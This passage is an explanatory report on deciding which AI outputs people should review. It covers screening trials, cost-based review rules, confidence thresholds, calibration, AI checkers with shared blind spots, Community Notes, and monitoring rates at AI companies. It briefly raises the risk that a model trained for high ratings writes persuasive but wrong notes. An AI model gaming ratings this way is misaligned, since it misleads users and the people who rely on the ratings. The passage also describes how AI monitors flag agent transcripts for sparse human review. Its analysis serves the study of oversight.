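The score helped the radiologists decide where to concentrate. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and cancer appeared in fewer than 1% of all mammograms but in about 7% of those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to exploit this effect, expecting radiologists to miss fewer cancers in mammograms they knew were high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on those they knew were low-risk. Automation bias could have undone the benefit, but the unchanged rate of false alarms suggests that the radiologists did not simply accept the software's marks.

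Such a score is useful only if it is high where the problems are, and overall accuracy does not guarantee that. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's to reach the same reliability.

Sweden's screening also started with two readings of each mammogram. The savings came from dropping the second reading for low-risk mammograms, so a trained person still looked at every image. In a hospital where only one doctor glances at each AI-drafted letter, dropping a reading would leave some letters with no reader.

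Several other conditions helped, and much of the work in which people check AI output lacks at least one of them.

| Condition | In the Swedish trial | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed caseload | The number of mammograms depended on how many women were due for screening. | Preprint servers receive more papers when papers become easier to write. |
| Later confirmation | Biopsies confirmed the cancers found, and two years of follow-up revealed many of those missed. | A patient may take a wrong dose without anyone tracing it to the letter. |
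| Trained readers | Of 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. | Some people at hackathons accepted AI-written code in fields they did not know. |
| One narrow question | The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back. | A reviewer of a legal brief must judge its facts, citations and arguments. |

Later confirmation may be the hardest of these to replace. Without it, the researchers could not have known whether single reading missed more cancers. If a hospital checked its "low-risk" letters less carefully than the others, it would find fewer errors in them even if they contained just as many, so the sorting would appear to work.

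The trial has limits even within breast screening. It took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could rely too much on the software once they believe it is safe.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Outside imaging, a large trial in primary care had a less encouraging result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a language model that read their notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it.

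Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. The researchers consider a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a small one.

The model did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the AI. The typical consultation took 11 minutes with or without it, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

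In this trial the AI system checked the officers' work, and they left much of its good advice unused. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model issued its most serious warning. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573. The experts judged the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

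Ignored warnings may be only part of the explanation. Patients' outcomes after a clinic visit also depend on things outside the clinic's control, and most patients recover. With only about 100 failures in each group, even a worthwhile improvement would have been hard to detect. Simulations based on the first results suggested that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

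## Which outputs should go to a person?

In the Swedish trial, only the mammograms with the highest risk score were read by two radiologists. Most organisations that use AI also have to choose which outputs a person should review, because they can't afford to have someone read everything carefully and because reviewers may make some good outputs worse.

### The review rule

An output is worth reviewing if, on average, the harm that review prevents outweighs the cost of the review and any harm it causes. If an output has probability r of containing a problem, and the problem would do harm H if the output were released, the expected harm without review is rH.

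A review costs k. The reviewer fixes a problem with probability f, which avoids harm of rfH on average. But with probability s the reviewer makes a sound output wrong, and each wrong correction does harm W. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

rfH > k + (1 − r)sW

If reviews were free and both kinds of error did equal harm, this would reduce to the break-even ratio, and f/s would have to exceed the number of sound outputs per faulty one.

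Suppose an organisation produces a million outputs, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, contain a problem. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 4,750 of the problems and misses 250. It also flags 19,900 problem-free outputs, for 24,650 flags in total. Reviewers spend three minutes on each output they check, which costs $1.47 at the paralegal's wage, and fix 80% of the problems they see.

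| | Flagged outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 24,650 | 975,350 |
| Number with a problem | 4,750 | 250 |
| Share with a problem (r) | 19.3% | 0.026% |
| Hours to review them all | About 1,230 | About 48,770 |
| Problems fixed | 3,800 | 200 |
| Wages per problem fixed | About $9.50 | About $7,200 |
| New problems, if reviewers spoil 1% of sound outputs | 199 | 9,751 |

If reviewers read only the flagged outputs and make none of them worse, 1,200 problems remain, including 250 that the detector missed and 950 that the reviewers missed. Reading all the other outputs would take about 40 times as long and fix 200 more problems. The actual number of extra fixes would probably be lower, since people miss more problems when problems are rare.

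Reviewers sometimes wrongly change outputs that were fine, which is a stronger reason not to have them read everything. Even if they spoil only one sound output in 1,000, reading the unflagged outputs creates about 975 problems and fixes 200.

In this example, better reviewers would also help more than a better detector. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 95% to 99% would leave 160 fewer problems, while raising the reviewers' success rate from 80% to 90% would leave 475 fewer.

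### Likelihood and severity

On these figures, an unflagged output is worth reading only if fixing a problem in it is worth more than about $7,200. Correcting a misspelt street name is not worth that much, but preventing a tenfold insulin overdose probably is. A hospital could therefore have a person read every letter that gives an insulin dose, flagged or not, and skip unflagged appointment reminders.

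Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied this reasoning to a model that predicts each day whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. With a perfect reviewer, the rule simplifies to r > k/H, so a prediction of "safe" should go to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%.

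The reviewers were simulated, and the result depended on illustrative weights for errors and reviews. When the researchers reduced the weight of a missed warm day to that of five reviews, their routing system did slightly worse overall than using no review at all.

If an organisation doesn't have enough reviewers for every output that passes the test, it should rank those outputs by how much a review would save and review them in order, starting with the largest saving, until the reviewers run out of time. Yu and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest total cost if the risk estimates are right.

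Some doubtful outputs need something other than an ordinary reviewer. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), on software that classifies security flaws in vehicles, holds back the least certain results until more evidence is available. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models moderate online content and give reasons for any uncertainty. Cases with unclear evidence went to a senior reviewer, while cases that the platform's rules did not cover prompted a rule change, which could also settle later cases of the same kind.

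### Confidence thresholds

To apply the review rule, an organisation must estimate r for each output. The simplest estimate comes from the AI system's own confidence, either a percentage the system generates or a figure software calculates from the probabilities behind its answer. The organisation accepts outputs whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

More elaborate estimates don't always work better. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models. It ranked the errors slightly better than confidence did, but routing by it created a larger overall burden, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day compared with 0.416 for confidence alone. This was because the second model had too few examples to estimate risks near the 1% threshold accurately. It sent 44% of days to review, against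 31% for confidence alone.

Other signals can help identify errors when a model sounds sure of nearly everything. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions, with reviewers able to check 10–30% of the answers. For models that committed too readily to an answer, a program that examined their internal activity caught more errors than any score based on their output. For one model whose output was already informative, the program did no better than those scores.

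### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's skill. Suppose an AI system is 70% sure of its answer to a case that reviewers get right only 60% of the time. A threshold of 80% sends the case to a person, who is more likely than the system to get it wrong. If the system is 85% sure of its answer to another case, the same threshold keeps that case from reviewers, even if they would get it right 99% of the time.

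Learning to defer addresses this by training the system on past cases that include both an expert's answers and the correct ones, so that it learns which cases the expert handles well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a training method with a theoretical guarantee. In the basic version, the ideal rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. That rule is based only on accuracy, so an organisation that pays its reviewers also has to include their cost.

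The method needs many cases that experts have already answered. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour, but experts do change, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. At those rates, false alarms rise from about 17 to 28 for every 100 mammograms without cancer.

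Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and hands over fewer cases when it drops. The system did better than the standard method in tests, but the reviewers were simulated. In practice, it could measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it handed over, and only if someone later established the right answers.

### When confidence misleads

A fixed threshold works as intended only if the AI system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. A company that accepted 1,000 of them would expect about 20 errors but get about 180. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

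A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and five models scored worse on calibration than a system that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence. Most of these models have since been replaced, so their ranking matters less than the gap between accuracy and calibration.

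An overconfident system can still be useful for triage if it is less confident when it is wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open mathematical conjectures, estimating that it had at least a 50% chance of settling each one. Its estimates were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. An organisation could send people the 10% of such a system's outputs with the lowest stated confidence, even if those percentages are high. It could also use cases with known answers to measure how often outputs with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

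Neither remedy works if a model's confidence also ranks its answers in the wrong order. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which of several texts a teenager had written, and three of them were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Sending those three models' least confident answers to people would have directed reviewers towards the answers more likely to be correct.

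*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with small models on hard questions of knowledge and reasoning. Even among the fifth of answers in which the models were most confident, 63–86% were wrong. Using confidence to choose which questions to send to a bigger model worked little or no better than choosing at random. This is weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger, and the study did not send the questions to people.

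### When the cases change

A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), small AI models judged pieces of text and sent doubtful ones to a stronger model. A threshold chosen on development data sent 10% of the items to the stronger model in one benchmark but none in another. The researchers concluded that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled examples of the cases it will be used on.

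A model's confidence often stays high in unfamiliar conditions. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten new measuring stations, it was wrong on 34–83% of days, depending on the station, but routing by confidence sent only 8–36% of days to review. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that classifiers became confidently wrong when conditions changed, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital.

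Yu and colleagues also tried a separate check on whether each day's measurements resembled the training data. It flagged every day at all ten stations, and sending them all to a person was safe but saved no work.

Some statistical methods set a threshold so that the rate of unreviewed errors stays below a chosen limit. *RouteNLP* (2026) cautions that this guarantee holds on average, not for each case, and only while new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that updating the AI model can also change its calibration. An organisation should therefore retest its threshold after each update.

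The number of flags may barely change when a detector starts missing more problems. Suppose the outputs in the million-output example change, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 95% to 70%. It now flags 23,400 outputs instead of 24,650, a drop of only 5%, because most flags were false alarms. But it misses 1,500 problems instead of 250.

### Sampling the unflagged outputs

Reviewing flagged outputs shows how many flags are correct, but not how many problems the detector missed. To estimate that, someone has to read a random sample of the outputs it did not flag.

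Unflagged outputs may still have problems even when a sample of them has none. If reviewers read n unflagged outputs and find no problems, the 95% upper bound on the share with a problem is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no problems in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

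If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing, the bound is 0.1%. That still allows for about 975 missed problems, almost four times the true number. The rule also assumes they overlook nothing. If they catch only 80% of the problems in the sample, the bound rises to 0.125%, so the sample deserves slower, more careful reading than the flagged outputs get.

Measuring a very low error rate takes a large sample. About one in 3,900 unflagged outputs has a problem, so reviewers would need a sample of about 11,700 to expect it to include three of the 250 problem outputs. Reviewing the sample at three minutes per output would take 585 hours, nearly half the time they spend on the flagged outputs, and would correct at most a few problems.

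A smaller sample can still reveal a sharp decline in the detector's sensitivity. On average, 3,000 unflagged outputs contain fewer than one problem when sensitivity is 95%, but between four and five when it is 70%. Reading them takes 150 hours, a modest amount of work to find out that the detector has stopped working well.

### The READY test

In September 2026 Scale AI published READY, a method for measuring how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. Chatrath and colleagues tried it on 16 agents that each audited the same 750 cases from patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and it had to state its confidence.

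The researchers used half the cases to choose each agent's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. They calculated the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together as:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

An agent passed if the lower end of the estimate, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate and both passed, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong.

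A model could pass and still leave many wrong answers unreviewed. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability with review was 85.6%, which implies that about 84% of the answers it didn't send to reviewers were right. About 11 of every 100 audits would therefore contain wrong answers that no one had checked.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the reviewers. Nobody reviewed the cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, then repeated the calculation with other values.

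| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review throughout, but the difference ranges from 1.6 to 27.2 percentage points. The assumed 90% may be too high, because the cases an agent is least sure of are probably harder than average, and seeing the agent's answer first may sway a reviewer, as wrong suggestions swayed radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Scale AI also sells data labelling and other work done by people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents need human review.

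Results at a single target are also noisy, because some agents use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 on 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate alone and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. The nearest threshold available for Qwen exceeded the target by 11 points.

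A much simpler rule did about as well as confidence alone. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to a person, along with any other answer below a confidence threshold. Averaged over all agents and targets, this required review of 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, but it reduced the number of reviews because those two kinds of answer were wrong more often. An organisation that knows where its AI system tends to fail can therefore use that knowledge to choose which outputs a person reviews.

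The main READY measure counts every wrong answer equally. The method allows an extra limit on severe errors, but the study did not apply one. Its 375 test cases would have been too few to assess rare disasters reliably, since the worst 1% is only about four cases.

### Who bears the unreviewed errors

A detector's average sensitivity can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose the million outputs are letters to a million patients, and 100,000 of the patients have records written in a style that the detector handles badly. Problems are equally common in both groups, but the detector catches 70% of them in those patients' letters and about 98% in the others. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but 150 of the 250 missed problems are in letters to a tenth of the patients. Each of these patients is about 13 times as likely as the others to receive a faulty letter that nobody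 reviewed.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that when a system answers only the cases above a confidence threshold, its average accuracy generally rises, but the accuracy gap between groups may widen. An organisation that looks only at the average will think the threshold is working.

The disadvantaged group can be an unexpected one. Hossen and colleagues used a single confidence threshold to pass half of all questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu to a larger model. The share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages, and English most often had the smallest share. Giving each language the same quota removed that difference and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but it did not consistently make the final answers equally accurate across languages.

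Sampling each group separately shows whether one of them has more of the errors. The general sample of 11,700 letters would contain about two missed problems from the smaller group and one from the larger, too few to compare the groups. About 2,000 unflagged letters from the smaller group alone would be enough to expect three missed problems.

The review rule also depends on whose harm the organisation counts in H. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the content-moderation company Zefr, estimated the cost of a missed error from the business lost when customers leave. By that estimate, one human review cost about 64% as much as one missed error, so under the rule even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only when the AI system's decision was more than 64% likely to be wrong. A viewer who sees a violent video, or a user whose harmless post disappears, may suffer harm that doesn't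 appear in the company's accounts. If H leaves that harm out, the rule will send too few of those cases to a person.

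## Can AI do the checking instead?

Organisations use triage to ration reviewers' time. They would not need to if a second AI system could check every output.

### The case for AI checkers

AI checkers are cheap. The language model in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient. At that price, checking a million outputs would cost $40,000, while three-minute human checks at a paralegal's wage would cost about $1.5 million. An organisation whose volume grows by 30% a year can buy 30% more computing power but may not find 30% more trained reviewers. Software also doesn't get tired after half an hour, or start to skim because the last hundred letters were fine.

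Some institutions already use AI reviewers at this scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026. In surveys, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews in some respects, including technical accuracy.

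AI reviewers can also do work that people skip. GPT-5.2 read the source code for one physics paper and found that the main text and the algorithm described the paper's central formula differently. A specialist who assessed this criticism was impressed, and said that reading the code would take too much time to do regularly.

### Three checks on a legal citation

Automation works best when it can compare an output with a record, for example to catch an invented court case. Hicks describes a free service from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find.

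A citation can be wrong in other ways, and they are harder to check.

| Question | How software can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A program looks up the citation in a database of court decisions. | A real case that is missing from the database looks invented. |
| Is the quotation accurate? | A program compares the quoted words with the text of the decision. | An exact quotation can leave out words that change its meaning. |
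| Does the case support the claim? | A language model reads the decision and compares it with the claim. | The model may misread the decision, and no database holds the right answer. |

Suppose a court writes, "We reject the argument that a hospital is liable for a contractor's mistakes." A brief could cite this real case and quote only the words "a hospital is liable for a contractor's mistakes," which state the opposite of what the court decided. A language model would probably catch an error this obvious. It is harder to judge whether a ruling about hospitals also covers a dental clinic, because two competent lawyers might disagree. Hicks writes that checking whether a case supports a point still takes a careful read.

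Most errors in existence checks are false alarms, as in İlter's first audit of scientific references. A person can usually resolve one in a few minutes by finding the work the check missed.

Checks of meaning are less reliable, although published error rates for legal citations are hard to find. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a similar task, deciding whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. It was right on 92.7% of 164 pairs that people had already labelled. Its accuracy fell to 83.5% when it also had to say whether each pair differed in target, criticism or only evidence. A legal checker with 92.7% accuracy would misjudge about two of the 30 citations in a brief.

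Scientific publishers face the same problem. Ansorge, a hydrologist, explains in *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (2026) that publishers' software mainly confirms that a cited work exists and has a valid identification number. Ansorge examined a published passage that cited papers from 2018 to 2024 for the idea of "virtual water", the water used to make a product, although John Antony Allan introduced both the term and the idea in the 1990s. A program that compared each sentence with its source might approve all these citations, because a recent paper can describe the idea correctly without being its origin. Ansorge noticed the problem because of long experience in the field, and few reviewers have that experience in every topic a paper covers.

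Ansorge suggests that authors submit a short reason for each citation, such as "source of the definition" or "source of the data". Software could then check the cited work against that reason instead of having to infer one. Ansorge acknowledges that authors might have AI write these reasons too.

### Shared errors

If one checker misses 10% of errors, an organisation could add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. The table shows how many of 1,000 errors would get past every checker if each misses 100.

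| Number of checkers | They miss errors independently | Half of each checker's misses are shared | They miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| Three | 1 | 50 | 100 |

If the checkers' misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the 100 errors that the first missed, which leaves ten, or 1% of the total. In the middle column, 50 errors are invisible to every checker, and each checker misses another 50 at random. A second checker catches nearly all of the first one's random misses. Further checkers catch almost nothing more, because the 50 invisible errors remain.

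AI checkers can miss the same errors because developers train them on much of the same text and an organisation usually gives them the same documents. If a hospital's medication list shows an old dose, every checker that relies on the list will approve a letter with that dose, whichever company made the checker.

An organisation can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by planting known errors and counting those that both miss. Suppose each checker misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors. If both miss the same ten or so, the second catches about 90 of the errors the first missed and is well worth adding. If both miss the same 95, the second catches only five of them and is nearly useless, even though it is just as accurate as the first when tested alone.

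### Reviews of Nature-family papers

The best evidence on shared errors comes from the study by Kim and colleagues, published in May 2026. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, the code and web search. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from these reviews.

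Individually, the AI reviewers did well. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Part of this lead may come from the limit of five criticisms per AI review, which would tend to exclude minor ones. A smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, 86.2% compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer.

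Some of the mistakes came from overlooking available information. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in its data, although the paper gave an equation for doing so. Others came from not knowing a field's norms. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such details internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them.

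To compare panels, the researchers combined existing reviews of 53 papers in different ways. The table gives averages per paper.

| Panel | All criticisms | Criticisms that only one panel member raised | Of those, correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
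| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

A panel of two humans and one AI would provide as many useful criticisms raised by only one reviewer as a panel of three humans, with fewer comments to read. Three AIs provided less than half as many of these criticisms.

The gap between 11.5 and 3.1 distinct issues somewhat overstates the human panel's advantage. An issue that two reviewers raise does not count as distinct, even though the author still learns about it, and the five-item limit lowered the AI panel's total. But only 24% of the AI panel's criticisms were distinct, compared with 45% of the human panel's. The limit cannot explain that difference, because shorter lists give reviewers fewer chances to repeat each other.

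These counts show that AI reviewers find the same problems, and other figures in the study suggest that they also miss the same ones. A single AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that experts had rated correct, significant and well evidenced, so it missed 64%. If three AI reviewers missed criticisms independently, all three would miss about 26% of them (0.64³), but they actually missed 41%. The excess may not all be due to similar training, because some problems may be hard for any reviewer to notice. Whatever the cause, a journal that relied on three AIs would miss those problems.

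Newer models don't necessarily make better reviewers. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark whose score combines the share of a model's criticisms that are sound with the share of the best human criticisms that the model also raises. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100, slightly below the older Opus 4.5 at 50.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, below GPT-5.2 at 47.4. GPT-5.4 lost points partly because it raised fewer criticisms, and its score rose to 58.6 when the researchers increased the limit on criticisms from five to 15. How people set up an AI reviewer can therefore matter more than which version they use. All these models now have successors, and the benchmark does not show whether those share fewer errors.

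### Judging research proposals

A reviewer can compare a finished paper's claims with its data, but a research proposal has no results yet, so its reviewer has to predict whether the work would be worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgement about AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the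 time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Random guessing on 92 pairs would nearly always score between about 40% and 60%, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

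Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

The test measures agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the test can't show whether the researchers were right. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time or a web search might raise the scores of both.

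### Community Notes

AI can also do some of the writing and leave the judging to people. Community Notes, which the social platform X launched in 2021, lets users add short notes giving context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has since adopted the system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposes that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

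The rating system tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average level of all ratings and i_u is how generously this user tends to rate. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the program infers from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

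Suppose a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone with viewpoint +1 likes note A, and everyone with viewpoint −1 dislikes it. The program can fit these ratings with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both groups like note B, so its ratings require f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5. Even if 990 of the 1,000 people who rate note A have viewpoint +1, its helpfulness score, i_n, stays at zero.

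The formula therefore rewards a kind of independence that similar AI reviewers lack. Agreement between people with different biases is better evidence than agreement between people who share one, but it is still evidence that a note is helpful, not that it is true. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to earn high ratings could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, backed by what looks like solid evidence.

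Faster writing also increases the number of notes that people have to rate. If users give 50,000 ratings a day, 1,000 notes can get 50 ratings each, but 10,000 notes can get only five each. Li and colleagues suggest reusing an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Someone would have to decide when two posts are similar enough, and a badly matched note could make users lose trust in the system. The proposal came before any results from live use, so it does not show how serious the overload would be.

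### Review rates at AI companies

Inside AI companies, software does nearly all the checking of AI agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies' own reports. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

The flags cover one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read at most one in a million of them. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts went on to further review. Each company chose its own measure, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

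At three minutes each, reading every flagged transcript at Anthropic would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of about 125 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take at least 62,000 people. These figures don't measure how many serious problems are in the transcripts nobody reads. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want the US government to set a common standard for reporting such problems.

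### Who checks the checker?

An AI checker can be wrong, so a person or another program has to check it, and that check can be wrong too. If every check needs another, the process never ends. Ansorge worries that reviewers would end up "auditing the AI's audit", and proposes that the software score each citation so that reviewers look only at those with low scores. This saves time only if the high scores are reliable, which is the point in dispute.

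The same argument applies to people. A senior prosecutor confirmed the decision that relied on the nonexistent *R v J*, but few would conclude that a second opinion is worthless. A fallible check is still useful if its errors are rare enough and differ from those of the check before it. An organisation needs to know a checker's error rates, which it can estimate by periodically having people label a sample of the same cases.

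Kim and colleagues did this in their own study. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, far too many to read, so GPT-5.4 judged them all. On the 164 pairs that people had labelled, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% for similar pairs and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers used these rates to correct the totals with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (share labelled similar + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

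If GPT-5.4 labels 6% of pairs as similar, the corrected share is (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%. Just over half of the matches would be false alarms, and nobody would know this without the human labels.

When the thing being counted is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected figure a lot. If the true specificity were 95%, the same 6% would mean a true share of 1.2%, and at 98% it would mean 4.7%. A sample of 164 pairs cannot distinguish these possibilities well. The study's estimate of the overlap between a human and an AI reviewer was 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. The formula also corrects only the total and does not identify which pairs GPT-5.4 got wrong. That is enough for a researcher who needs an average, but not for checking that the dose in a particular patient's letter is right.

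Calibration also requires people who agree on the answer. When two scientists rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they gave the same rating 59.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' ratings 56.7% of the time, which is almost the human level. But because the scientists often disagreed with each other, matching their ratings is weak evidence that a checker is right.

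High agreement can be misleading too. Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the scientists had rated about 89% of these criticisms as correct, so a program that approved every one would have agreed with them about as often. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to filter the reviews from three-human panels, it removed about 64% of the criticisms that experts had judged inadequate, but also about 42% of the good ones.

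## Why keep a person responsible, and what does the law require?

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system so accurate that human review makes its decisions worse overall. The office decides 100,000 claims a year, and the system alone gets 2% of them wrong. When caseworkers review every decision, they overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, and the error rate rises to 3%. Review then produces 1,000 extra wrong decisions a year, and the office must also pay the caseworkers' wages.

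Some reasons for keeping a person involved have nothing to do with the error rate. Someone should answer for a decision, and the claimant should be able to contest it. Unusual circumstances may call for discretion. People may also accept a decision from an official that they would reject from a machine.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

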